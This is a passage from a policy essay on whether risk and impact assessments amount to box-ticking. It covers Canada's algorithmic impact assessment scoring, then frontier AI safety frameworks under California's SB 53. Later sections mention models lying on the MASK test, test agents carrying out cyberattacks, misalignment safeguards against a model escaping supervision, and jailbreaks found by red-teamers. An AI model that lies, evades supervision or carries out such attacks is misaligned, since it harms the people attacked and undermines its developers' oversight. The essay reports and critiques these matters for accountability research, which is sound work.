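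Risk answers can add up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Mitigation answers can earn up to 77 points, for example for consulting people, checking data quality, keeping an audit trail or protecting privacy. The raw score is the number of risk points. If the team earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the raw score falls by 15%. The result, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four levels. Under the April 2023 version of the Government of Canada's directive, the main differences between the levels were:

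| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little to no impact) | 0–25% | None | May be fully automated | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | May be fully automated | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Deputy head |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board |

At Level II and above, the department must also tell people that it uses an automated system and give anyone it refuses an explanation. At Level III and above, it must publish a plain-language description of the system and have staff take training courses.

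Suppose a system for deciding benefit claims has a raw score of 93 out of 169 risk points (55%), which puts it at Level III. If the team also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80.5%), a 15% deduction lowers the score to 79 points (47%), and the system drops to Level II. The department then no longer needs a human to make the final decision or approval from its deputy head, its most senior civil servant. With one mitigation point fewer (79.2%), the system would get no deduction and stay at Level III, where both are required.

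The deduction gives teams a reason to add safeguards, and it can bring a system down from Level III only if the raw score is below about 59%. But the safeguards that count toward it don't have to address the risk that put the system in Level III. A team can earn part of the deduction by protecting privacy, which does nothing to correct a wrong refusal, and then drop the human decision-maker if the system falls below Level III.

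The Secretariat also tells teams that do not know the answer to a question to choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the team gets no credit, but it rewards ignorance on risk questions, where a team that never investigated a risk gets the same score as one that investigated and found none.

The weights are also odd, because a system could receive the maximum for impact and for type of decision and still score only 60 / 169 = 36%, or Level II, if it raised no concerns elsewhere. In practice, systems with severe effects will usually score points for their data and design as well, but a department that treats the level as a measure of how badly a system could hurt someone will sometimes be wrong.

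One published assessment covers a machine-learning tool that looks for employment insurance claims where a recalculation would change nothing. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give it 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. That places it in Level I, which doesn't require peer review, notice to claimants or human involvement. More mitigation points would not have reduced its duties, because it was already in the lowest level. This may be reasonable for a tool that finds claims nobody needs to reopen, but the level depends on the team having answered the risk questions correctly, and no outside expert has to check those answers at Level I.

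### What Canadian departments published

The directive took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. By February 2021 the government had published one assessment, submitted by the Treasury Board itself, according to *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* (Borthwick, 2021). There were five by the time of a staff review in 2022. Kaye counted 22 in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, an August 2024 article for the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group. Nearly half concerned the immigration department.

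*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems from 42 federal bodies in Canada's AI register, which the government first published in November 2025. The gap between those 409 systems and the 22 assessments doesn't measure non-compliance. About 44% of the systems were still in development, and 86% served the government's own staff, often for tasks such as translation or search that need no assessment. The register fields that the paper describes include each system's users, vendor and data sources, but none records whether the directive applies. Canada therefore has the same problem of null compliance as New York City, even though the government wrote both the rule and the register.

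The Department of National Defence did no assessment for two AI hiring services that it used to recruit executives. Borthwick reports that a spokesperson explained this by saying AI had not made the final hiring decisions. This was a poor reason, because the directive also covered systems that only recommend a decision. The department could have given a better reason, which is that the directive did not apply to internal services such as hiring at the time. The government has since extended the directive to cover them.

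*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* (2022) found that departments had published some assessments only after the system was in use. The directive had set no deadline, so a department could wait until the assessment could no longer influence the launch. Departments also had to arrange peer reviews but did not have to publish them, and the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action against anyone. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who were officials on the policy team, wrote the review for consultation, and it is not an official government position. They attribute the low number of assessments partly to the April 2020 cut-off and the pandemic, and they suspect that many departments did not know about the directive.

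The government fixed several of these problems in April 2023. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to publish the assessment before launch and extended the directive to internal services. Departments must now also publish a peer review, or a plain-language summary of it, before launch. Under the government's *Complete the review checklist*, reviewers check whether the supporting documents back up the answers and whether any discrepancies would change the system's level. This is a sensible check on a questionnaire that the project team scores itself, but it starts at Level II, so a team that wrongly scores its system at Level I avoids the review that might have found the mistake.

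Verification remained weak. In autumn 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed measures to "increase and verify departmental compliance". Under the proposal, a senior official would approve each assessment and sign a summary confirming that the system was fair, effective and transparent and met the directive's requirements. The Secretariat would receive the summary before launch and publish a yearly overview. The government appears to have adopted at least part of this, since the Secretariat's May 2026 guidance says departments must approve their updated assessments. Signing makes an official answerable, which can matter a great deal inside a bureaucracy, but the summary is just another document unless someone checks whether it is accurate.

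### A completed assessment: the visa triage tool

The immigration department's assessment of its visa triage tool is a good test of quality because the department completed the form and obtained a peer review. The tool sorts temporary visa applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Officers decide all refusals and make the final decision on every application. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the assessment and the peer review with what visa applicants wrote on Reddit.

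The department scored the tool at Level II but rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", mainly because the tool can only approve. The form is mostly fixed choices, and only nine of its 65 risk questions require a long answer. The assessment mentions bias tests, audit trails and records of overrides, but repeatedly states that these are not public. It gives little detail on which facts about an applicant determine the sorting.

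The peer review was more substantial. The National Research Council, a federal research body, examined the model, a decision tree (a sequence of simple yes-or-no tests), and recommended that the department experiment with more complex models. The department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain. The documented recommendation and the department's reasoned response are some evidence that the review was not a formality. However, the council mainly reviewed the modelling, not how officers use the tool, even though officers make the refusals.

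Applicants had other worries. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five forums, and about 5% of the posts concerned temporary visas. People guessed at how much money they needed in the bank, compared waiting times, and described how a delay would affect them. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would hurt their future chances. A tool that can only approve applications can still affect such people if speeding up straightforward cases makes others wait longer. The researchers argue that the assessment does not adequately capture waiting as a harm.

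These posts can't show that the tool caused any delay or refusal, and applicants who had problems are more likely to post than those who got their visas. The department's low rating may be correct. But it relies on the argument that a tool that never refuses anyone does little harm, and readers can't test that argument from the published answers.

Lawyers have nevertheless found the assessments useful. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia who has criticised the process, told Kaye that they are his main public source on the systems that affect his clients. The department also once published its analysis of how a work-permit tool affects people by gender and age. Lawyers had previously requested such analyses with little success. They learned from this one that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the system categorised applicants. A lawyer can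 use that information in a client's case even if writing the analysis changed nothing inside the department.

### Why organisations tick boxes

Andrew Selbst, a law professor, anticipated this split in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). In his account, an assessment has two purposes: to make an organisation consider harm before it builds a system, and to leave a record policymakers can learn from. Only the organisation knows enough about its system to write the assessment, so the law has to leave it some discretion, which companies will use to limit their liability and protect their profits. Selbst therefore expects the first purpose to be hard to achieve in the short term, but thinks the second can succeed even when compliance is partial.

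The Canadian record supports Selbst on the second purpose. Tao learned something from an imperfect set of documents, and the Secretariat used its experience to revise the questionnaire several times. The record also suggests that his explanation of why assessments fall short on the first purpose is incomplete. Canadian departments have no profits to protect and have faced no penalties under the directive, yet they also published few assessments, some of them late. Lack of time, staff and awareness seems to have been enough to cause this. If so, removing the commercial motive would not by itself prevent box-ticking.

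Ari Waldman, also a law professor, is more pessimistic. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) applies a theory that the sociologist Lauren Edelman developed by studying workplace discrimination law, which holds that companies respond to vague laws with visible structures such as policies, training and forms. Their compliance staff treat these structures as proof that the company obeys the law, and over time regulators and courts do the same, whether or not the company's conduct has changed. Waldman calls this symbolic compliance. He describes companies that turn privacy assessments into checklists, often with software from outside vendors, while engineers design products with little reference to them.

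Waldman's evidence comes largely from interviews and company practices, so it can show how symbolic compliance works but not how common it is. His theory depends most on its last step, in which the authorities accept documents as proof of compliance. The Canadian proposal for a signed summary fits the theory uncomfortably well, because the Secretariat responded to doubts about one document by asking for another.

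Courts do not always accept a completed assessment as sufficient. South Wales Police wrote a data protection impact assessment for a system that scanned faces in public and compared them with a watchlist. A lower court accepted the assessment in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal found it inadequate in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, applying the UK's law-enforcement counterpart of the GDPR's Article 35. The force had left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and the assessment had not properly dealt with the resulting risks to people's rights. It took a lawsuit and an appeal to establish that the assessment had missed this central problem.

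Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, explain box-ticking without assuming bad faith. An "impact" in an assessment is a category that the organisation can describe and measure, and it may be remote from the harm people experience. A team can answer every question honestly and still miss what matters to those affected. The visa assessment fits this explanation better than it fits Waldman's. The department answered a question about rights, gave a reason and obtained a technical review, while applicants were mainly worried about waiting and unexplained refusals. More enforcement would not have helped much, because the department had answered the questions on the form.

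### What research on privacy assessments has found

Data protection impact assessments provide surprisingly little evidence on how often assessments change anything, even though private companies write them in large numbers. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (2024), a systematic review by Leonardo Iwaya and colleagues, covers 45 studies of how organisations use privacy assessments in practice. Only four were quantitative, the 28 qualitative studies had methodological weaknesses, and some results across the literature contradicted each other. Iwaya and colleagues concluded that evidence on whether the assessments work remains scarce.

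Few outsiders see these assessments, and the organisations that share theirs are probably more conscientious than average. Published reports usually include little about which options the team rejected or who objected. Even researchers who conduct careful interviews have trouble determining what a team would have done without the assessment. An engineer may credit the assessment for the removal of a data field that the team would have deleted anyway.

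The available research can help identify the conditions under which a privacy assessment has an effect, but it doesn't show whether most assessments are box-ticking. For identifying those conditions, a few well-documented cases are more useful than a survey.

### When writing the assessment changed the project

The best comparison is between the US State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which have the same duty. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to assess the effect on privacy before they develop or buy technology that handles personal information. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares how the two departments handled radio-frequency chips, which a device can scan from a distance.

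The State Department planned to put RFID chips in passports. Its privacy assessment was cursory, and the original design would have let anyone with a suitable reader pick up the holder's data without permission. The department added shielding and access controls after more than 2,000 people commented on the proposal, nearly all critically. The Department of Homeland Security, which was testing chips in foreign visitors' entry forms, considered privacy much earlier. Its chip carried only a reference number, and the personal information was kept in a separate database.

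Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference mainly to staffing and organisational structure. Congress had given Homeland Security a chief privacy officer, who had expert staff. Privacy specialists also worked within the programme, and an outside committee advised the department. The State Department had no comparable office. Both agencies worked under the same statute and used similar technology, so the wording of the duty cannot explain the different results. However, the projects differed in other ways, and two cases can't establish a general rule.

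Canada's experience was similar. Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, who help run the Canadian process, told Kaye that early assessments often came from IT departments, whose staff might know little about law or human rights. Assessments improved when departments brought in lawyers and specialists in the relevant field. Deshaies also thought they were more robust when departments worked with his team, which is optional. Deshaies and Hall have an interest in presenting the process as improving, which makes their admission that quality varied more convincing. They also co-wrote the 2022 staff review, so Kaye's article and the review are not independent sources.

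The Dutch government used an impact assessment to get changes from Microsoft, a much more powerful counterpart. In 2018 the Ministry of Justice and Security commissioned a consultancy, Privacy Company, to assess Microsoft Office, which ran on about 300,000 government workstations. Privacy Company examined the data that Office sent to Microsoft and found that it included detailed information about how employees used the software. Microsoft documented little of this collection and offered few ways to switch it off. The ministry published the assessment and negotiated with Microsoft, which changed the software and the contract terms. A follow-up assessment in 2019 found that the changes had resolved the high risks in the new desktop version.

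This assessment came years after the government had started using Office, so an assessment does not always have to be early to have an effect. The findings had consequences because the Dutch government was a large customer that could buy less or demand different terms. A small employer with the same report would probably have achieved nothing.

Writing an assessment may also change how the people completing it think. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), 38 university students took on roles such as product manager or machine-learning scientist and completed one of three forms, including Canada's, for an imagined AI system. Questionnaires before and after the exercise gave preliminary evidence that it could change their views of the system's risks and of experts' responsibility for them. But the students had chosen a course on AI ethics, and they had no launch date or sales target to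 meet. The study therefore supports only the claim that a form can prompt reflection in people who are already willing to do it.

Organisations can also involve outsiders before a launch. When San José planned to detect potholes, tents, lived-in vehicles and other objects in street images, the city's privacy office worked with the research institute Data & Society on a process that would let community groups respond to the pilot and influence its scope. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes concerns that many residents raised during this work. Such a process could reveal the kind of harm that the visa assessment missed, if the city is willing to change the pilot.

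Four conditions recur in the successful cases: the assessment starts early, experts inside the organisation have authority, outsiders read the result, and some decision depends on it. The last seems the most important. The Dutch assessment was late but still affected a purchase. If an assessment cannot alter a design, delay a launch or end a contract, nobody has a reason to take it seriously, even if it starts early. Canada built this link to decisions into its levels, which is the best feature of its system. But the link also gives teams a reason to aim for a lower level, so it works only if someone checks their answers.

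### Signs of box-ticking

An outsider can look for the following signs of box-ticking in any risk document. None of them is proof, since a harmless system may need only a short assessment that changes nothing. A skilled writer can also avoid most of them. Several together are good reason to ask for the evidence behind the document.

- **Late date.** The organisation completed or published the document after it had launched the system or signed the contract.
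- **No consequence.** The document names no result that would have delayed, changed or stopped the project.
- **No trace of change.** It mentions no rejected option, altered design or unresolved disagreement.
- **Low ratings with thin reasons.** The authors rate a harm as minor by describing how the system works, without evidence about the people it affects.
- **Missing unknowns.** The authors admit no uncertainty, or treat a question they could not answer as an absence of risk.
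- **Evidence out of reach.** The document mentions tests and reviews, but no independent reader has seen them.
- **Nobody with authority.** The project team assessed itself, and no named person outside it could have refused approval.
- **Recycled text.** The wording stays the same from one system to the next, or after a major change to the same system.

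## Are frontier safety frameworks becoming box-ticking too?

Frontier developers publish far more than a Canadian department does when it answers a questionnaire, and some of them describe failed tests in detail. Their documents are weaker on decisions, often leaving unclear what result would stop a launch or who inside the company could stop one. This weakness matters more for frontier developers than for deployers because frontier developers write the standards they must then follow.

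### The developer writes its own standard

The Treasury Board chose the questions in Canada's assessment and set the points for each answer, and New York City prescribed the formula for its impact ratios. A department can answer carelessly, but it cannot change the scoring. A frontier developer chooses its own capability thresholds, tests and responses, and can change all of them later. SB 53 requires it only to cover the listed topics and follow the framework it wrote.

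Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants a stronger federal law, points out that a company could meet these terms by writing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. The company could also drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* similarly concludes that the act provides "disclosure of intentions" where verified compliance is needed. No large developer has gone as far as the group's example, but a company can weaken its framework without going that far.

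Suppose two companies each train a model that completes 70% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. The first promised not to release any model that scores above 60% without an outside review. The second promised to consider appropriate safeguards in light of its test results. Both companies discuss the score and release their models without a review. Only the first has broken the law, although the public faces the same danger from both. A cautious lawyer would advise any company to use the second wording.

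The fine is probably a small part of this incentive. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could cost it much more in lost customers and other lawsuits. These costs also fall mainly on companies whose promises were clear enough for a violation to be identified.

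### What the five frameworks contain

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the broadest 2026 study of the frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. For safety frameworks, the experts considered how a company identifies risks, whether it has measurable thresholds that trigger a response, which mitigations it commits to, and who governs the process. The experts chose their own weights for these indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

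Five of the nine companies had published frameworks. The table gives their grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published just before SB 53 took effect, and the reviewers' main findings.

| Company | Dec 2025 | July 2026 | Content and thresholds | Who decides | Changes to earlier promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Most detailed definitions, risk tiers and threat models; thresholds mostly qualitative | A named officer, with some outside review | Now only considers a pause, depending on competitors |
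| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | Thresholds need to be more measurable | Leadership can override the safety advisers | Can adjust requirements if competitors do less |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Sound security levels; thresholds need to be more measurable | Unclear who could halt a launch without the executives | Pause commitments in effect void |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Strong threat modelling, but undisclosed thresholds | Board has no stated power over launches | Weaker pause commitments |
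| xAI | D+ | D | Some useful thresholds, but no procedure links them to launches | Nobody defined | None singled out |

Once the law applied, two companies' grades went up, two went down and one stayed the same, and each change was a single step. The panel gained a member between the two editions, and with so few graders, that could be enough to move a grade by one step. The institute also could not verify what companies claimed about themselves. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, an advocacy group whose lawyer has publicly accused OpenAI of not following its framework. The grades are best read as informed opinion, and the specific criticisms are more useful than the grades themselves.

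An earlier study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), used a stricter method and found the same weakness. It scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The study acknowledges that low scores may be natural in a field this young, but it also concludes that many commitments are too vague to hold a company to account.

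Two frameworks can cover the same topics but commit companies to very different things, and a reader could easily miss the differences. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks vary in how often companies test, how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold, and how far they promise to go in response. One company may promise to pause development, while another promises to delete a model's weights.

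Checking which topics a policy covers is therefore a poor test of its quality. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found provisions on accountability in 12 company policies, including all five in the table. Yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI had no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body. An "accountability" section can satisfy a checklist without giving anyone the power to refuse a launch, as the theory of symbolic compliance would predict.

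OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows a different kind of mismatch, because the company wrote it before SB 53 existed. The framework is aimed at "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far above SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. An accident that killed 200 people would fall within the act but below the framework's threshold, though OpenAI notes that its wider safety work also addresses smaller harms.

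Precise numbers do not guarantee a binding rule either. In August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying models that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to models designed for coding, as Brittney Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these policies and is one of the industry's more persistent critics. A later xAI model scored 49%, but a limit that allows a model to lie in almost half of the test cases is not demanding. The coding model was released before SB 53 made developers' own promises enforceable, and xAI would take a greater legal risk if it did the same today.

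Google faced a similar complaint after the law took effect. Its framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode that lets its Gemini model reason for longer. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said it had also done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own risk report.

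Gallagher infers that Deep Think was already running on the new model. If so, customers used the model for a week before they could read its report. Some Canadian assessments were late in the same way. Google did not confirm the inference, and some of the improvement may have come from longer reasoning rather than a new model. An outsider cannot tell which, because the company decides what counts as a material increase.

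### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has had a voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the act and other legal requirements. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also sets out capability tiers and describes how the company approaches mitigations, protects model weights and responds to incidents.

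Anthropic said the older policy would remain voluntary and express what the company thinks best practice should be as AI changes, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. This motive is reasonable, because a company that could be sued over every sentence might stop publishing goals it isn't sure of meeting, and readers would learn less about its plans.

But the split also determines which promises California can enforce. Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner than the voluntary policy and argues that it defines risk tiers without attaching binding mitigations to them. Anthropic says the same document explains its approach to mitigations. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can explain its approach to mitigations without committing to specific ones.

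The distinction mattered within two months. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the voluntary policy and dropped its central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Explaining the change, Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

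Karnofsky's explanation is a warning about strict rules as well as weak ones. If finding a model dangerous would force a company to stop while its rivals continued, everyone involved in the testing would have a reason to hope for a finding of lower risk. A stricter framework could then produce less honest risk reports unless someone else checked the tests.

SB 53 did not require Anthropic to explain this change, because the duty to justify changes applies only to the framework that the act requires. When Anthropic published that framework, it argued that the law would keep companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified. Anthropic abandoned this commitment openly, but it had made the commitment in a separate document that it kept outside the law's scope.

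The voluntary policy probably also contributed a good deal to Anthropic's B-. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited the company for its Responsible Scaling Officer and criticised version 3.0 of the policy by name. The best-graded framework may therefore not be the one a California court would apply. SB 53 still covers the voluntary policy in one respect, because it bans misleading statements. The attorney general might have a case if Anthropic claimed to follow the policy while ignoring it, but would have none if Anthropic simply rewrote it.

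### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The release led to the first public accusation that a company had broken the act by failing to follow its own framework.

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

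OpenAI's risk report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), describes three tests of this capability. The model solved professional hacking puzzles, looked for and exploited known kinds of weakness in web applications, and attacked a simulated network from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass the threshold on all three. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

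OpenAI acted on this rating, as the law intends companies to do after assessing a risk. It monitored conversations for dangerous requests, limited the most capable cyber functions to logged-in users, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity.

#### The disputed safeguard

The argument concerned a different safeguard, against misalignment, the danger that a model works against its developer's intentions. OpenAI's framework calls for protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI was already using the model internally and monitored that use only after the fact. It acknowledged in the system card that such monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report the framework describes.

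The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI did not think the model had this ability.

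The disputed passage is in a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, where OpenAI explains how an autonomous model that could bypass technical controls might escape its supervision. The safeguard column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of any model with High cyber capability, without that added condition.

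Other parts of the framework give OpenAI's reading some support. The general rule calls for safeguards that minimise "the associated risk", which here involves autonomy. A second table lists long-range autonomy separately and requires a report on misalignment safeguards if the model also has High capability in a tracked category. That entry would add little for cyber models if High cyber capability alone were enough.

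Outside readers mostly sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler agreed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, is more neutral evidence because it was written before anything depended on the answer. It concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The plain wording favours the critics, but the "probably" suggests that the text was less clear than some of them later claimed.

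#### Two ways to treat uncertainty

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that substitute tests had shown no such capability and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it acknowledged having no robust test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the ability, especially since a less advanced predecessor had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

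Some evidence in OpenAI's own system card supports the critics. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, observed that GPT-5.3-Codex was still finding new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. That observation alone does not show that the model meets the framework's definition, which requires it to carry out something like a serious cyberattack without direction, but it does make a confident denial harder to defend.

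OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. It also could not properly measure the model's long-range autonomy, but in that case it relied on weaker tests and assumed that the model lacked the capability. Because of the second assumption, OpenAI did not have to finish a safeguard that was not ready. Deployers who fill in Canada's questionnaire can benefit from not knowing in the same way.

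OpenAI had also made this problem more likely in April 2025, when it moved long-range autonomy out of a category with its own thresholds and made it a subject for further research. To its credit, it explained the change in the framework. Ten months later, by its own account, a safety duty depended on a capability for which it had no threshold or good test.

OpenAI clarified its framework in a note in the system card, published on launch day, and promised to make the meaning explicit in a later version. It presented the note as a statement of what it had always meant, so on its view it had made no material change that SB 53 would require it to justify. If regulators accept such notes, a company can loosen a rule on launch day without amending it. Calvin thought OpenAI should have either updated the framework before the release or admitted to not following it.

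#### What the attorney general did

A representative of the California attorney general told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. Prosecutors normally decline to comment in this way, but it left other developers without knowing whether the state accepted OpenAI's reading. They could reasonably conclude that an ambiguous sentence had worked in OpenAI's favour.

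As far as is publicly known, nobody has since ruled on the allegation. Experts questioned the same safeguard again in July 2026, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks its test agents carried out that summer, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies.

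#### Is the system card box-ticking?

In most respects, the GPT-5.3-Codex card looks like a document that OpenAI took seriously. It lists the limits of each cyber test and the risks that remain. It also includes findings that a company only trying to fill the page would have left out. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that defeat a safeguard across a whole range of dangerous requests, and found six that worked completely. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another in about ten hours.

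But OpenAI decided not to delay the launch over the six jailbreaks and promised to fix them. It cited the nature of the jailbreaks and its other layers of protection, but did not state there how bad the results would have to be to stop the release. The decision may well have been right, since an attacker would still face monitoring and a possible ban. A reader can see that OpenAI ran the tests and took the results seriously, but cannot tell whether any result would have changed the launch date.

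### Does a fast-moving science need flexible rules?

The best argument for letting companies write their own frameworks is that nobody else knows enough to do it well. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who agrees with John Bailey that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Anthropic favours a minimum set of flexible, lightweight requirements that can adapt as experts agree on good practice. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, argues that because the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour, the disclosures are the way to learn what later rules should contain.

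The history of OpenAI's cyber tests supports them. The company introduced its simulated-network test in April 2025. In July it rebuilt its hacking puzzles, partly because some had become trivial, then added scenarios to the network test in August, in November and for GPT-5.3-Codex. If California had written the April tests into law, companies would soon have been reporting scores that no longer distinguished a dangerous model from a harmless one. xAI's limit on lying shows that companies can also pick a bad number on their own.

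Companies sometimes stretch this argument too far. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was partly about a missing test, which no law could have supplied, but it was mainly about whether a safeguard applied to any model with High cyber capability or only to an autonomous one. One clear sentence would have settled that without fixing any test scores. Likewise, a company can state who may overrule its safety advisers, and OpenAI does. Its leadership can reject their recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. A company can leave its tests open to revision and still commit to what follows a bad result, who decides, and what it will assume when it cannot measure something.

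The EU's code of practice goes partway in this direction: companies choose their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable. Gallagher would go further and stop companies from writing the standards themselves. She would follow American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Without this change, she doubts that audits would achieve much, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had complied. The audits that Illinois requires will have the same problem.

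### Are the quarterly summaries worth filing?

The quarterly internal-use summaries that large developers send to Cal OES look more like the routine paperwork that the deployer laws require. The Reason Foundation, which generally supports the act, objects that these summaries are due "even when nothing has changed" and could become a formality that buries the important information. It thinks the summaries will be useful only if Cal OES analyses them and shares what it learns in ways that help regulators understand the risks better.

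This was a prediction, and outsiders cannot check it because the summaries are confidential. It also makes the duty sound slightly more rigid than it is. The duty depends on an assessment being made, so a developer may not need to send a new document for a quarter without one. That reading would reduce pointless filing, but it would also let developers send fewer documents by doing fewer assessments.

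Defenders of SB 53 do not appear to have answered the criticism directly. They could fairly reply that something usually changes, as Anthropic's run of new internal models suggests. The Future of Life Institute found that companies still examine the risks of internal use too little. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and that testing finished after the model was already widely used inside the company. The state could at least learn of such a gap from regular summaries.

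A summary that reports no change can also have some value. It puts the company on record as having checked, and if an incident later shows that the company knew of a problem, the attorney general can compare the dated summary with the company's internal files. This only works if the summary is specific. "We identified no material change in risk" would be of little help. A company that hadn't checked would find it hard to list the models in internal use, the tests run on each since the last summary and any safeguards switched off. But the developer decides how much detail to include, as it does with its framework.

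## Can an outsider test what the documents claim?

Anyone with the hiring records can recalculate the figures in a New York City bias audit. But a frontier developer's risk report mostly concerns disasters that have never happened, and even thousands of tests without a failure are weak evidence that they won't.

### What an impact ratio shows

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 100 of the men and 54 of the women. The selection rates are 25% for men and 18% for women. The impact ratio for women is their rate divided by the highest group's rate, or 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72.

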